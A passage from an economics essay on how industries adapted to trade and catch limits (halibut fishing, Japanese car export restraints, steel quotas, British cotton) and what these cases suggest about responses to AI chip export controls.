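The last of these is an example of Lucas's point about expectations, since boats entered the fishery in anticipation of a rule.

In 1995 the United States gave Alaskan boat owners individual shares of the catch, and the season grew to eight months. Owners no longer had to race, so the catch per day fell even though the fleet had lost no technology. The high daily catches had depended largely on the earlier rules.

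### Japanese cars, 1981

From the spring of 1981, Japan limited the number of cars it exported to the United States. The exported cars became more valuable, mainly because the cars themselves changed. Suppose the limit lets dealers charge $1,000 more for any Japanese car. A $5,000 model then costs $6,000 and a $10,000 model costs $11,000. The better car now costs 1.83 times as much as the basic one instead of twice as much, so more buyers choose it. A 25 per cent tariff would raise the prices to $6,250 and $12,500, so the better car would still cost twice as much.

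Japanese compact trucks faced a 25 per cent tariff from August 1980 but no limit on numbers, so they offer a comparison with cars. In *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, Feenstra (1988) studied both from 1979 to 1985 and found substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in the quality of trucks, as the price example predicts.

*Product Variety Trade and Growth* attributes half of the rise in Japanese car prices from 1980 to 1985 to better features. It uses truck prices to estimate what cars would have cost without the limit, and finds that the limit had added about $1,000 to the price by 1983 and 1984. This estimate assumes that, apart from the effect of the tariff, car and truck prices would otherwise have moved together.

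Manufacturers needed no new technology for this, since they could add existing features or export more of their expensive models. The upgrades were also worth less to buyers than their usual price. In another paper, Feenstra estimates that a quarter to a third of the upgrades' value was lost, because buyers would not have chosen so many extra features at normal prices.

Upgrading of this kind can be quick. Boorstein and Feenstra found that when the United States limited steel imports between 1969 and 1974, the average quality of those imports rose by 7.4 per cent, with the strongest increase in the first year. The rise came from a change in the mix of products, and exporters can change their mix without redesigning anything.

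European evidence makes it harder to attribute all of the upgrading in cars to the limits. Japanese carmakers also agreed to restrict their exports to France and Germany, and *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* finds that the cars sold there improved between 1981 and 1983. But the limits appear to have become strictly binding only around 1984 in France and 1985 in Germany. The carmakers may have been anticipating tighter limits, or they may have been shifting to better cars anyway. The comparison with trucks partly addresses this problem for the United States, but the pattern would be the same if carmakers were already moving upmarket in cars and not in trucks.

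### What decided the response

| Case | Main channel | Size of the change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | New technology for a substitute | 5 to 8% more yarn per pound of Indian cotton | Simple patents in the first year; higher yields within about five |
| Halibut | More boats and lines per day | At least 7 times the catch per day | Licensed vessels more than doubled in two years |
| Cars | Better cars | Half of the price rise from 1980 to 1985 | Within four years |
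| Steel | Better mix of products | 7.4% higher quality | Mostly in the first year |

The largest and fastest responses used existing resources. Owners in the halibut fishery could bring in boats from other fisheries, and steel exporters could ship more of their expensive products. Designing machines for Indian cotton took longer and had a much smaller effect on output per pound of cotton. The British cotton industry went through a severe slump despite the new machines, and production recovered fully only after the American Civil War.

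Market size affected whether anyone developed new technology. India was the only alternative supplier large enough to justify new machines, and Britain's big machinery industry could sell them to many mills. Access to other people's knowledge could shorten development, as when halibut boats adopted a hook from the tuna fishery.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

The case of Japanese cars suggests that how a rule counts compute will influence which chips people buy. A quota on the number of chips would encourage buyers to choose the most powerful ones allowed. A quota on total rated operations would favour chips with more memory and faster connections, which can do more useful work for the same rating. The US rules have mostly limited the specifications of each chip. Nvidia's H20, which has slow arithmetic but excellent memory and connections, is a similar response.

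Chinese AI chips are in some ways like Indian cotton. They are an available but less convenient substitute, and Huawei has put a lot of work into software that makes them suitable for training. China's AI industry is large enough to make that work worthwhile, while a small country under the same restriction might have to rely on tools others had developed. The theory also suggests that if researchers and data are poor substitutes for chips, developers will concentrate on saving compute instead, because methods that get more from each chip become more valuable as chips become scarce. This would fit the argument that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, though the cotton case doesn't test that argument.

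An engineer could design a new gin without using much cotton, but AI developers need chips for their experiments, so they probably have a harder time finding ways around a chip shortage.

Regulators can also respond when people adapt. The United States restricted the H800 and later the H20 after Nvidia had designed them to comply with earlier rules. The halibut fishery is a closer parallel to this than the blockade, because its regulators shortened the season as the fleet's catching power grew. The blockade was not aimed at British mills, and nobody tightened it because the mills had learned to use Indian cotton.

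The halibut commission wanted to limit the total catch, so every gain in catching power made its task harder, whoever made the gain. In that respect, the commission was more like a government that caps every training run than one that uses chip controls to keep a rival behind.

These cases may also make adaptation look easier than it usually is, because all of them involve market economies with working substitutes. Scarcity doesn't always produce an effective response. The Soviet bloc faced Western controls on computer exports during the Cold War, and its computer industry remained behind. But central planning also held the industry back, so its failure to catch up doesn't show how much the controls achieved on their own.
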